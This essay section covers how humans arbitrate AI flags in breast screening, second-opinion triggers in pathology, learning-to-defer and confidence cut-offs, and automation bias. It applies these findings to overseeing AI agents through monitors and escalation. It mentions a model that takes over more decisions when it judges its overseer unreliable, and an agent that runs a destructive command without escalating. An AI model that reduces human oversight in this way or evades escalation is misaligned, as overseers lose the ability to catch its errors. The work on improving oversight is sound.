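In 36 women, the arbitrators rejected a marked area that contained no cancer. Their judgement of that area was sound, though a recall might still have led to the right diagnosis by luck. In another 20, the cancer was one of several marked areas. The clearest losses are the 24 cases in which the system marked only the cancer. Even in those cases, nobody knows whether tests would have confirmed a cancer that doctors did not diagnose until months or years later.

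The arbitrators also had information that the AI system lacked, because it analyses only the current mammogram. Of the 93 women, 75% had earlier images, compared with about half of all the women arbitrated in the AI arm. For 66% of those with earlier images, the arbitrators said that comparing them with the current mammogram had changed their decision. A spot that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, so a lack of change is normally a good reason to dismiss a flag.

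The percentages in the study allow a further check on how well the arbitrators separated the system's correct flags from its wrong ones.

| Women flagged by the AI system | Number | Overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screen | about 332 | 13 (4%) |
| Cancer diagnosed later | about 105 | 80 (76%) |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |

The arbitrators overruled the system about as often when the woman had a cancer that was found later as when she had none, so *u* was no higher than *v* for the cancers that human readers had originally missed. Some of the system's flags led to recall without arbitration because the first reader agreed, but this probably has little effect on the comparison.

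One explanation is that the arbitrators, like the original readers, could not see the later cancers. Another is that some of the system's flags were correct by chance. It flagged about 7% of women without cancer, so it would have flagged around 26 of the 371 women with later cancers even if their images showed no disease. It flagged about 105, and roughly half of those flags marked the correct place, which is too many to be chance alone. The system was detecting real signs of cancer, but its boxes did not help the arbitrators tell those signs from its mistakes.

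How the system presented its findings may have contributed. It drew boxes without indicating a confidence level or the type of abnormality. It also marked an average of 1.27 wrong areas per woman among the 93, compared with 0.52 across all women with cancer. In a later survey, 15 of 21 arbitrators said they "somewhat trusted" the system, the second-lowest of five options, and 12 thought it flagged too many calcium deposits. Because 93% of arbitrated cases were free of cancer, the arbitrators had good reason to be sceptical.

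### A colleague's flag and an AI system's flag

Arbitrators may also hold an AI system's flag to a higher standard than a colleague's. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports figures from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women. Two radiologists and an AI system read every mammogram, and any that at least one of them flagged went to a consensus discussion for a decision.

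| Flagged by | Recalled after discussion | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI system only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists only | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI system and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% |

After discussion, a lone flag from a radiologist was three times as likely to lead to a recall as a lone flag from the AI system, but those recalls were much less likely to find cancer. Every 1,000 lone flags from the AI system led to about 46 recalls and 10 detected cancers, while every 1,000 from a radiologist led to about 142 recalls and 5 detected cancers. The trial's researchers, led by Karin Dembrower, interpret this as a sign that radiologists rely on colleagues more than on the AI system and may recall too few of the women it flags.

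The figures do not prove that. If radiologists recall only the most obvious 4.6% of AI flags, a large share of the women recalled will have cancer, but the next woman on the list may be much less likely to have it. The researchers also accept that the signs in AI-only cases may be harder for a person to see. They plan to count interval cancers among the dismissed women, which would help settle the question.

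The evidence that radiologists trusted each other too much is stronger. When both radiologists flagged a woman and the AI system did not, she was recalled after discussion 57% of the time, and only one in 40 of the women recalled had cancer. The lack of an AI flag was useful evidence that these women were healthy, but the radiologists seem to have given it little weight in their discussions.

### Three live services

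Other programs have let AI flags affect real patients. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes Scotland's GEMINI study, which sent women to an extra review when the AI system flagged them but routine double reading had not recalled them. Two or three senior readers carried out each review, with instructions to recall women even for subtle changes that might point to cancer.

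In the German PRAIM study, when the AI system flagged a mammogram that a radiologist had judged normal, the same radiologist decided whether to take the case further. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a "safety net" prompt that appeared only after the radiologist's normal reading, and only if the AI system considered the mammogram highly suspicious. The prompt showed the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. Accepted cases went to a consensus conference.

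*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a study at another German screening unit, treated the AI system as a third reader whose flag was enough to send a woman to the consensus conference. The conference was made up of the two original readers and a program director, so when only the AI system had flagged a woman, two of the three people deciding had already decided not to flag her.

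| | GEMINI | PRAIM | AI as third reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened with AI | 10,889 | 260,739 | 15,356 |
| AI flags that people reviewed | 1,345 (12.4%) | 2,233 (0.9%) | 861 (5.6%) |
| Recalls | 55 | 541 | 149 |
| Cancers | 11 | 204 | 10 |
| Cancers per 100 flags reviewed | 0.8 | 9.1 | 1.2 |
| Cancers per 100 recalls | 20 | 38 | 7 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women screened | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

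PRAIM's prompts were by far the most productive, mainly because its developers had set the system to flag only the most suspicious mammograms. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 prompts, or 48%. They spent a median of 99 seconds on mammograms that triggered the safety net, compared with 30 seconds on those for which the AI system gave no assessment. In GEMINI, 63% of the extra reviews took 30 seconds or less. GEMINI's Scottish readers were not necessarily careless, since more than half of their dismissals were based on earlier images that showed no notable change, and they found 3 of the 11 cancers in these quick reviews.

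According to de Vries and colleagues, GEMINI would have needed 896 reviews instead of 1,345 with a stricter threshold, and would still have found 10 of the 11 cancers.

Four of GEMINI's 11 extra cancers were in women who had already been through ordinary arbitration. A human reader had flagged each woman and an arbitrator had dismissed the flag, but the AI system's flag led to a second review. The system could not have recovered these cancers if the arbitrator's decision had been final.

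At the unit that used AI as a third reader, cancer detection rose by 9.5%, but consensus referrals rose by 61% and recalls by 22%. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI system had flagged were of a slow-growing type, which Lehnen and colleagues say may raise concerns about overdiagnosis.

These results look better than the London study's gain of 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women, but the designs differ. All three services added an AI system to two human readers. Warren and colleagues used AI to replace the second reader, so any cancers that only that reader would have flagged reduced the measured gain. Live services can also find cancers that nobody would otherwise have diagnosed for years, if ever, and the London study would have counted those women as healthy. PRAIM's 204 may overstate its gain, because the other radiologist may have flagged some of the same women.

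None of the three services knew how many cancers its reviewers had dismissed. Reviewers turned down 1,290 AI flags in GEMINI, 1,156 prompts in PRAIM and about 712 referrals at the other German unit, and follow-up was still too short to show which of these women would develop cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say they do not know whether rejecting the prompts was correct or a missed opportunity.

### Adding a more sensitive detector to an AI chain

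The same formula applies when a developer adds a monitor that flags dangerous commands and a person makes the final decision. Suppose the existing checks stop 60 of every 100 dangerous commands, and a new monitor flags 20 of the other 40. If the person upholds a quarter of those new flags, the total stopped rises to 65, compared with 80 if the person upheld them all. Replacing the monitor with one that flags 30 of the 40 would raise the total only to 67 or 68. Keeping the first monitor and helping the person uphold half of its correct flags would raise it to 70.

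Telling the person to trust the monitor more is a poor way to achieve this, because the person would then uphold more of its wrong flags too. The London arbitrators needed a way to tell right flags from wrong ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that the AI system should state what type of abnormality it has found and how confident it is, take earlier images into account and mark fewer wrong areas. A monitor for an AI agent could similarly name the folder that may be at risk and show that no backup exists. The person could then check a fact instead of judging whether a command looks dangerous, which is hard if people tend to overlook that kind of danger.

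Some flags could skip the arbitrator. Warren and colleagues mention recalling women directly when the AI system is very confident, so that further tests settle the matter. For an agent, the equivalent is a trial run in an isolated copy of the system. The copy must be realistic enough to reveal the harm. Trial runs are also too slow for every command, so they suit a monitor that flags rarely, as PRAIM's did.

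A dismissed flag can also lead to approval with a precaution. The Norwegian proposal is to screen women whose flags were dismissed again after a year. An easy equivalent in software is for the agent to save a copy of the files before it runs a command that a person has approved over the monitor's objection. The developer should keep a record of these commands and check later what they did.

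## Which cases should be sent for a second opinion, and to whom?

An arbitrator sees a case only after two people have read it, and few organizations can have every case read twice. Elmore and colleagues cite a survey of US laboratories in which pathologists had a colleague review only 6.6% of tissue samples before signing off. AI agents also ask an overseer about only some of their commands. In both settings, somebody has to choose a trigger for escalation that picks out the first decider's mistakes, and an overseer who will do better on those cases.

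### Nine triggers for one set of biopsies

Using the B-Path readings of 240 breast biopsies, Elmore and colleagues compared 12 ways of arranging second opinions. Nine of them differ in the trigger. A laboratory could ask for a second opinion:

- on every biopsy
- when the first diagnosis is invasive cancer, when it is DCIS or worse, or when it is atypia or worse
- when the first pathologist considers the case borderline, or considers it difficult
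- when the first pathologist wants one, when laboratory policy requires one, or when either is true

The other three arrangements vary the experience of the pathologists who give the opinions.

Elmore and colleagues simulated the second opinions. Between 27 and 30 pathologists had read each biopsy independently, so any three of them could be assigned as first reader, second reader and arbitrator. With 29 pathologists, there are 29 × 28 × 27 = 21,924 ways to fill those roles for one biopsy, and there were 5,145,480 across the whole set. The final diagnosis was the one that at least two of the three chose, or the middle one if all three differed. The third reading could therefore change the result only when the first two disagreed. If a biopsy did not meet the trigger for a second opinion, the first reading stood.

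Five million combinations are less evidence than they sound, because they all come from the same 115 pathologists and 240 biopsies.

| When the laboratory asks for a second opinion | Final diagnoses that differ from the expert panel's |
|---|---|
| Never | 24.7% |
| The first diagnosis is invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| The pathologist wants one or policy requires it | 19.2% |
| Always | 18.1% |

The other six triggers gave error rates between 19.2% and 23.9%. Reviewing every case removed about a quarter of the errors. Diagnoses that were too severe fell from 9.9% to 6.0%, and those that were too mild fell from 14.8% to 12.1%.

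About two-thirds of US pathology laboratories have a policy on second opinions, and most of those policies require one for a new diagnosis of invasive cancer. This is the trigger laboratories use most, but it did worst in the simulation, where the small improvement from it could be due to chance.

Sending every diagnosis of invasive cancer for a second opinion fails because it sends few errors for review. Pathologists diagnosed invasive cancer in 10.4% of readings. Invasive cancers made up 9.6% of the test set and pathologists recognized 96.1% of them, so correct diagnoses of invasive cancer account for 9.2% of all readings and wrong ones for only about 1.2%. Even an infallible overseer could have lowered the error rate only from 24.7% to 23.5%. Reviewing a random tenth of biopsies would have lowered it by about 0.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 0.8 points achieved by this rule.

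Laboratories may have good reason to check diagnoses of invasive cancer even if mistakes are rare. Elmore and colleagues point out that treatment carries serious risks, so a rare mistake can do a lot of harm. A developer might likewise send every command that touches a production database to a person, even if the agent seldom gets them wrong. But this rule protects against only one kind of error, so it should not count as a general check on the agent.

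### Reviewing only the alarms

Another weakness of escalating only severe diagnoses is that the overseer never reviews the other cases, and so cannot catch a severe one that was missed.

*Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019) shows the damage this can do. It reports the same kind of simulation on 240 skin biopsies, which 187 pathologists had sorted into five classes, from harmless moles to the more advanced invasive melanomas.

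| When the laboratory asks for a second opinion | Too severe | Too mild | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.3% | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| The first diagnosis is in the most serious class | 4.7% | 43.3% | 48.0% |
| The first diagnosis is any invasive melanoma | 3.8% | 44.7% | 48.5% |
| The first diagnosis is any melanoma | 3.7% | 44.8% | 48.5% |
| The pathologist wants one | 4.3% | 41.2% | 45.5% |
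| The pathologist wants one or policy requires it | 3.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| Always | 3.1% | 41.7% | 44.8% |

The three melanoma triggers reduced false alarms but increased misses, leaving the total number of errors about the same. For example, a pathologist working alone misdiagnosed 27.9% of the lesions that really were in the most serious class. When a first diagnosis in that class triggered a second opinion, the figure rose to 33.6%. Of these lesions, the overseers saw only the 72.1% that the first pathologist had diagnosed correctly, not the ones he or she had underestimated. They could therefore only add errors, and they overturned about 8% of the correct diagnoses.

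An AI agent that asks for help only with commands it considers dangerous has the same defect. Its overseer can wrongly approve a command the agent was right to flag, but never sees dangerous commands that the agent thought were safe.

Reviewing every skin biopsy halved the diagnoses that were too severe but did not reduce those that were too mild. Among moderately abnormal moles, the share of diagnoses that were too mild rose from 62.8% to 65.8%. When most readers make the same mistake, a majority vote makes that mistake more likely, as Eckhardt and Lee found with computer programs.

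### Errors that nobody doubts

Pathologists' own doubts were a better guide than the severity of the diagnosis. In the skin study, they wanted a second opinion on 43% of readings. Reviewing only those would have lowered the error rate by 2.4 percentage points, which is 77% of the 3.1-point reduction from reviewing everything.

The remaining 23% comes from errors that the first pathologist did not doubt. Elmore and colleagues also found such errors in breast biopsies. Single readings were more accurate when the pathologist did not think the case was borderline or difficult and did not want help, but a second opinion lowered the error rate in those cases too.

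Some errors remove the doubt that would have led to a referral. Breast pathologists wanted a second opinion most often when they had diagnosed atypia (66% of those readings). But in 35% of readings of true atypia, the pathologist had called the tissue harmless. Someone who has overlooked the abnormal cells has less reason to ask a colleague about them. Similarly, an agent that does not realize a folder is the only copy will be confident about deleting it.

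In 71% of the breast biopsy cases for which pathologists wanted a second opinion, their laboratory's policy would not have required one.

Some errors remain under every rule for choosing which cases get a second opinion. The error rate for atypia started at 52.2% and stayed above 34% under all 12 arrangements. When every biopsy had a second reading, 55.9% of atypia cases needed a third, and in 12.0% all three pathologists gave different diagnoses. Piepkorn and colleagues explain similar results in skin lesions by noting that the features pathologists look at, such as size and symmetry, vary continuously, so each pathologist has to decide where one category ends and the next begins. Piepkorn and colleagues suggest merging categories when the distinction makes no difference to treatment.

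An AI agent with a vague permission, such as "clean up old branches", would probably benefit more from a written rule about shared servers than from another reviewer.

### The choice of consultant

Three of the arrangements vary the pathologists' experience, measured by caseload. Forty of the 115 breast pathologists saw at least 10 breast biopsies a week. Working alone, they differed from the panel on 21.5% of readings, compared with 26.4% for the others. When these busier pathologists gave all the opinions on a biopsy, the error rate fell to 14.3% (95% confidence interval 10.9% to 18.0%), the lowest of any arrangement. The error rate improved most when a less busy pathologist read the biopsy first and busier ones gave the further opinions.

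Piepkorn and colleagues compared general pathologists with specialists (dermatopathologists). A third reader gave an opinion only when the first two disagreed.

| First reader | Second reader | Third reader | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | None | 52.8% |
| General | General | General | 50.1% |
| General | General | Specialist | 46.0% |
| General | Specialist | Specialist | 40.7% |
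| Specialist | None | None | 40.5% |
| Specialist | Specialist | Specialist | 36.7% |

General pathologists made barely fewer errors when they consulted other general pathologists, but almost a quarter fewer when they consulted specialists. A specialist working alone did just as well as a general pathologist who consulted specialists, so a laboratory that wanted only to minimize errors could have skipped the general pathologist and paid for one reading instead of two or three.

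The two arrangements lead to different mistakes. The specialist working alone gave diagnoses that were too severe in 6.5% of readings, compared with 3.3% when a general pathologist read first and specialists reviewed, but gave diagnoses that were too mild less often (34.0% against 37.4%). Specialists were also more likely than general pathologists to see something wrong in a harmless mole.

The specialists may have done better because of their training or because of regular practice, and the study cannot separate the two effects. Only 12% of them had been reading these lesions for 20 years or more, compared with 42% of the general pathologists, but 43% spent at least a quarter of their clinical work on such lesions, compared with 4% of the generalists. The specialists may also have learned the same conventions as the three experienced pathologists who set the reference diagnoses, which would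 make them look more accurate than they are.

In an AI chain, unlike in pathology, the first decider is usually cheap. A small model that gets the easy cases right can save a lot of money even if it contributes nothing on the hard ones. For the hard cases, the developer should check whether the small model's opinion adds anything to the larger model's.

### What second opinions cost

*Second opinion strategies in breast pathology* (2018) estimates the effects of nine second-opinion strategies across the US health system in the year after a biopsy. Without second opinions, 92.2% of biopsies would receive the expert panel's diagnosis, compared with 75.3% in the deliberately harder B-Path test set. Reviewing every biopsy would raise the 92.2% to 95.1%.

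The cheapest strategy was to review only first diagnoses of atypia, DCIS or invasive cancer. It would lower the annual cost of care by $142 million, from $6.049 billion to $5.907 billion, presumably because the extra readings cost less than the treatment they avoid. This strategy also had the lowest rate of over-treatment, at 1.8% compared with 4.7% without second opinions. Reviewing everything had the lowest rate of under-treatment, at 2.6%.

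We would expect that pattern from a trigger that sends only alarms for review. The saving also depends on counting only 12 months of costs, because unnecessary surgery costs money at once, while a missed abnormality may cost nothing until a cancer appears years later. Over a longer period, reviewing the passes as well might look like better value.

### An AI risk score as the trigger

The trigger for a second opinion can be independent of the first reader's judgment. In Sweden's MASAI trial, an AI-generated risk score from 1 to 10 determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for about 106,000 women, half of whom had ordinary double reading instead.

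| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to show that interval cancers would not rise by 20% or more. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial narrowly met its aim. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant and appeared for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones, which somewhat reduces the worry that the AI system was mainly finding more harmless cancers.

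According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, interim results showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload. If that means 44% fewer readings, women had an average of 1.12 readings instead of 2, so about one in eight had two readers.

The trigger may not have been the only cause of these results. The radiologists could see the risk scores, and on examinations that scored 8 or more they also saw the system's marks on suspicious areas. The marks may have helped them find cancers they would otherwise have missed, with or without a second reader. Separating the two effects would require a third group in which the score determined the number of readers but the radiologists saw neither scores nor marks.

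Still, the trial is good evidence that a screening program can drop most second readings without losing accuracy, provided that the AI system also supports the remaining readers. A score of 10 triggers a second reading even if the first radiologist would confidently have cleared the woman, which pathologists' self-referral cannot do. The risk is that a cancer gets a low score and the only radiologist also misses it. The interval cancer figures suggest that such misses were not a major problem overall.

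### How a model signals doubt

When the first decider is a language model, a developer needs a sign that its answer may be wrong. Zellinger and Thomson used the length of the model's reasoning, since models tend to write more before answering questions that are hard for them. They gave three reasoning models from 2025 500 difficult mathematics questions and withheld the answers with the longest reasoning.

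| Model | Error rate on all questions | After deferring the longest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 2.8% | About 1% (7.5% deferred) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8% | About 3% (20% deferred) |
| OpenAI o3 | 3.8% | No improvement |

This trigger worked very well for Qwen3. An error rate of 2.8% is 14 wrong answers, and deferring 38 questions left only about 5 of them. So 7.5% of the questions contained nearly two-thirds of the errors, whereas the invasive-cancer rule sent on 10.4% of readings and caught about 5% of the errors. These counts are small, though, and they leave out any mistakes the human expert would make on the 38 deferred questions.

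The failure with o3 matters more for anyone building such a system. Zellinger and Thomson speculate that the way OpenAI optimized the model's reasoning weakened the link between the length of the reasoning and the difficulty of the question. If so, a trigger that works on one model could fail unnoticed when the developer switches to another, because the agent would still ask for help at the same rate, but about the wrong cases.

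They also tried putting a faster, weaker model in front of the reasoning model. It answered the questions it was confident about, passed doubtful ones to the reasoning model and sent the most doubtful straight to the human. With the weaker model handling 60% of questions, Qwen3's system was 38% faster, but its average accuracy on the questions it kept fell from 99% to 93%. The speed gain was smaller than they expected because the weaker model answered the easy questions and left the reasoning model with the slow ones.

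Another option is to ask the model how sure it is. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested this on models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. When one correct and one wrong verdict were compared at random, GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence was higher for the correct one 55% of the time, and that of Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, 49% of the time. Chance would give 50%. On this evidence, these models' stated doubts were much less useful than the pathologists'.

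Jung, Brahman and Choi had more success by checking whether a model's verdict changed when it simulated different annotators. They showed the model a few preferences from one human annotator and asked for a verdict, then repeated this with the preferences of four others. The more the five simulated annotators agreed, the higher the confidence score. The score ranked GPT-4-turbo's correct verdicts above its wrong ones 72% of the time.

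### Setting the threshold

A confidence score still needs a cut-off below which the judge passes the case on. Jung and colleagues choose it with a set of 500 cases that people have already judged. Write *c* for the judge's confidence and λ for the cut-off. They want

P(judge agrees with people | *c* ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the rate of disagreement that the developer will tolerate. They begin with a very strict cut-off and loosen it step by step. At each step they count the disagreements among the cases above the cut-off and work out how high the true rate could plausibly be. They stop before that upper limit exceeds α.

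The upper limit makes a large difference. Suppose the developer will tolerate 10% disagreement and finds 18 disagreements in 200 cases, or 9%. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%, so the cut-off is too loose. Jung and colleagues tested several methods on summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement, and repeated each test 1,000 times with different cases.

| Method | Share of cases judged | Runs that met the target |
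|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo judges when at least 90% confident | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Cut-off that just meets the target on the test cases | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cut-off with the upper limit, three judges | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last method is an escalation chain. Mistral-7B judges each case first. If its confidence is too low, the case goes to GPT-3.5-turbo, and if that model's confidence is also too low, to GPT-4-turbo. The two cheaper models made more than half of the judgments.

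The guarantee covers only the 56% of cases that a model judged. Somebody else has to judge the other 44%, which are presumably the hardest. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the 500 used to set the cut-off. And it is a guarantee of agreement with most people, who may be wrong. If users habitually approve a kind of command that destroys data, a judge calibrated on their decisions will confidently approve it too.

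### Confidence when circumstances change

In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) works out when passing on low-confidence cases makes the rest more accurate. Suppose a developer sorts cases into bands by confidence and passes on those below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off never makes the remaining cases less accurate, wherever it starts, if and only if no band is more accurate than all the cases above it combined. As Doku acknowledges, this is close to saying that higher confidence has to go with higher accuracy. The paper is more useful for its evidence on when that relationship fails.

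Doku trained a model to predict how people would rate films, and used the number of earlier ratings as the model's confidence. Lower figures here mean more accurate predictions.

| Least confident predictions withheld | Error for new users | Error for later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.057 | 1.027 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 |

With new users, the model's problem was missing data, which the number of ratings revealed. With later ratings, part of the problem was that tastes had changed. A long record of old ratings made the model look reliable when it was out of date, and using that number to withhold a quarter of the predictions left the rest with a higher error than the full set. Training five models and withholding the predictions on which they disagreed worked better, lowering the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

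An agent could go wrong in the same way. It may have run a cleanup command hundreds of times in one repository and be very confident about it, even though the team stopped making backups yesterday. If it escalated only unfamiliar commands, it would not send this one to anyone for review.

Doku recommends checking the confidence bands on fresh data before relying on a cut-off. When a model assigned patients to a type of care across 10,000 hospital stays, its accuracy rose steadily from 23% in the lowest band to 94% in the highest. Yet only 3% of stays cleared the cut-off at which the model was 93% accurate, so the other 97% would still go to the overseer.

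### Sending each case to whoever is likeliest to be right

A confidence cut-off doesn't account for how likely the overseer is to be right. If the model has a 60% chance of being right and the overseer has a 50% chance, passing the case on makes an error more likely. Learning to defer corrects this by estimating both chances for every case. When there are several experts and all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to send the case to the expert most likely to be right about it, if that expert's chance is higher than the model's own (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*).

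An invented example shows how this differs from a cut-off. The percentages are each party's chance of answering correctly.

| Question about a command | Agent | Stronger model | User | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it also delete branches on the server? | 70% | 95% | 60% | Stronger model |
| Did the user want those branches deleted? | 70% | 75% | 98% | User |
| Will an undocumented tool accept this option? | 55% | 50% | 30% | Agent |

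The agent is equally unsure about the first two questions, but they should go to different overseers. It is least sure about the third, so a cut-off based on uncertainty would escalate that question first, even though no available overseer would do better than the agent. The agent could run a harmless test of the option instead.

Estimating each expert's chance of being right requires a record of how they answered cases whose right answers are known. Montreuil and colleagues show that common training methods can misuse such records. One method gives extra weight to a case for every expert who got it right. If six of eight experts were right, the case counts seven times as much as in ordinary training, so the system learns mostly from easy cases where the choice of expert hardly matters. Another method credits only one of the experts who were right and lowers the scores of the others, so the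 system can stop using a specialist who is excellent on a rare kind of case. Montreuil and colleagues avoid both problems by estimating each expert's chance separately.

Zellinger and Thomson object that retraining a large language model around one person's strengths is impractical, particularly for developers who only rent access to the model. They would rather choose a person who suits the model. A small separate model that only decides where to send each case might avoid the retraining, but it would still need the records.

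An expert's chance of being right can also change during the day. Mou and Wynn cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. But the English readers in the CO-OPS trial raised fewer false alarms as they worked through their much shorter batches. A developer therefore has to measure how overseers' performance changes over time rather than assume it gets worse.

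Mou and Wynn's method learns how an expert's accuracy usually changes over a session and adjusts to whether the expert's recent answers were right. It defers more cases while the expert is doing well and keeps more when the expert's accuracy drops. They compared it with ordinary learning to defer, using simulated experts. In an image-labelling task based on three real annotators, it raised the whole system's accuracy from 90.4–93.9% to 93.7–94.8%. It also did better on chest X-ray and hate-speech tasks.

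Nearly all of the gain came from knowing how the expert's performance usually changed over a session. In the image task, withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 percentage points, though feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. This is encouraging for AI oversight, where people seldom learn whether an approval was right. A developer who knew that reviewers made more mistakes after two hours could get much of the benefit by scheduling escalations accordingly.

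The simulations probably overstate the method's benefits. Mou and Wynn exaggerated the radiologists' decline to make differences between the methods visible, and their simulated experts were equally likely to err on easy and hard cases. When they replayed the three annotators' real answers, the gains were similar, but the smallest could have been due to chance.

The method also learns about an expert only from the cases it defers to them. If it stops consulting someone who is tired, it cannot detect that they have recovered, so Mou and Wynn suggest deferring an occasional case to check. They also warn that the model takes over more decisions when it rates its overseer as unreliable. If the model is wrong then, there is less human oversight to catch the error. They recommend that experts should always be able to override the model.

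## How well do people catch the errors of AI systems that consult them?

The right to override a model is useful only if the person can tell when the model is wrong. When researchers give people machine advice that contains errors, many follow the erroneous advice. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard evidence against them. It can lead someone to act on a wrong suggestion, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

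### Computer prompts on mammograms

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) studied how often readers miss a cancer that a computer aid has also missed. The aid marked suspicious areas on a printed copy of the mammogram. Twenty British readers used it to examine 60 cases. Thirty of the cases were cancers, including 20 chosen because the aid had failed on them. The readers caught so few of these 20 that the researchers then recruited 19 others to read the same films without the aid.

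| | Caught with the aid | Caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid marked the cancer (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Aid marked only the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Aid marked nothing (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers (30) | 52% | 68% |

Experienced readers later judged six of the cancers probably invisible. Excluding those six, readers caught 33% of the unmarked cancers with the aid and 54% without it.

The readers with the aid had used it in an earlier trial and knew that it marked most mammograms, so an unmarked one was reassuring. In each earlier set of cases, it had left only one or two cancers unmarked. This time it left nine unmarked, and nobody told the readers. Of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, five thought the prompts had become more useful because fewer were distracting. Relying on the lack of prompts had been reasonable but became dangerous when the aid performed worse.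 Developers would put their users in the same position if an update made a monitor stop flagging some kinds of dangerous command.

Alberdi and colleagues could not randomize the two groups, because they recruited the second only after seeing the first group's results. But the unaided group had fewer radiologists (6 of 19, compared with 12 of 20), so better qualifications probably do not explain its higher sensitivity.

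An aid can also do harm without changing average performance. In the earlier trial, 50 readers read 180 mammograms both with and without the aid, and the original analysis found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the trial, sorting the readers by how well they separated cancers from healthy cases unaided, and the cancers by how many unaided readers missed them.

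With the aid, the 44 weaker readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easy cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), a gain of about 32 correct decisions. The six best readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers when they used it (3.4 to 25.7), a loss of about 13. The aid had correctly marked 82% of the easy cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones.

The harm to the best readers is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. There were only six of them, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs after seeing the pattern. Readers picked for doing well unaided would tend to do slightly worse on any other reading, though Povyakalo and colleagues doubt this mattered much.

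Explicit wrong suggestions can have a larger effect. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

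### Doctors who consult a language model

Doctors trained to question a model's answers can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

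Doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered advice with errors planted in three cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered scores on them by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician adds that about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read a wrong recommendation.

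However, the trial had no group without advice, so it can't show how much of the lower score in the group with planted errors came from doctors abandoning a correct answer. Any doctors who would have missed the diagnosis alone, but made it with a correct recommendation, would also lower that group's score.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions, then saw the answers of a language model called CORA, with the sources it cited, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor rejected the correct advice 36% of the time (61 of 171 decisions). When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor gave up the correct answer 35% of the time (17 of 48).

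In those figures, the doctor decides first. The same counts can show what would happen if CORA decided first and the doctor had the final say, as in an escalation chain.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer right | 577 | 31 | 608 |
| Doctor's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 | 128 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

The doctors corrected 34% of CORA's errors (31 of 92) but changed 10% of its correct answers to wrong ones (67 of 644). Consulting CORA clearly helped the doctors, but giving them the final say raised the number of errors from the 92 CORA would have made alone to 128. These were multiple-choice questions, though, so the doctors had no patient to examine and no information that the model lacked.

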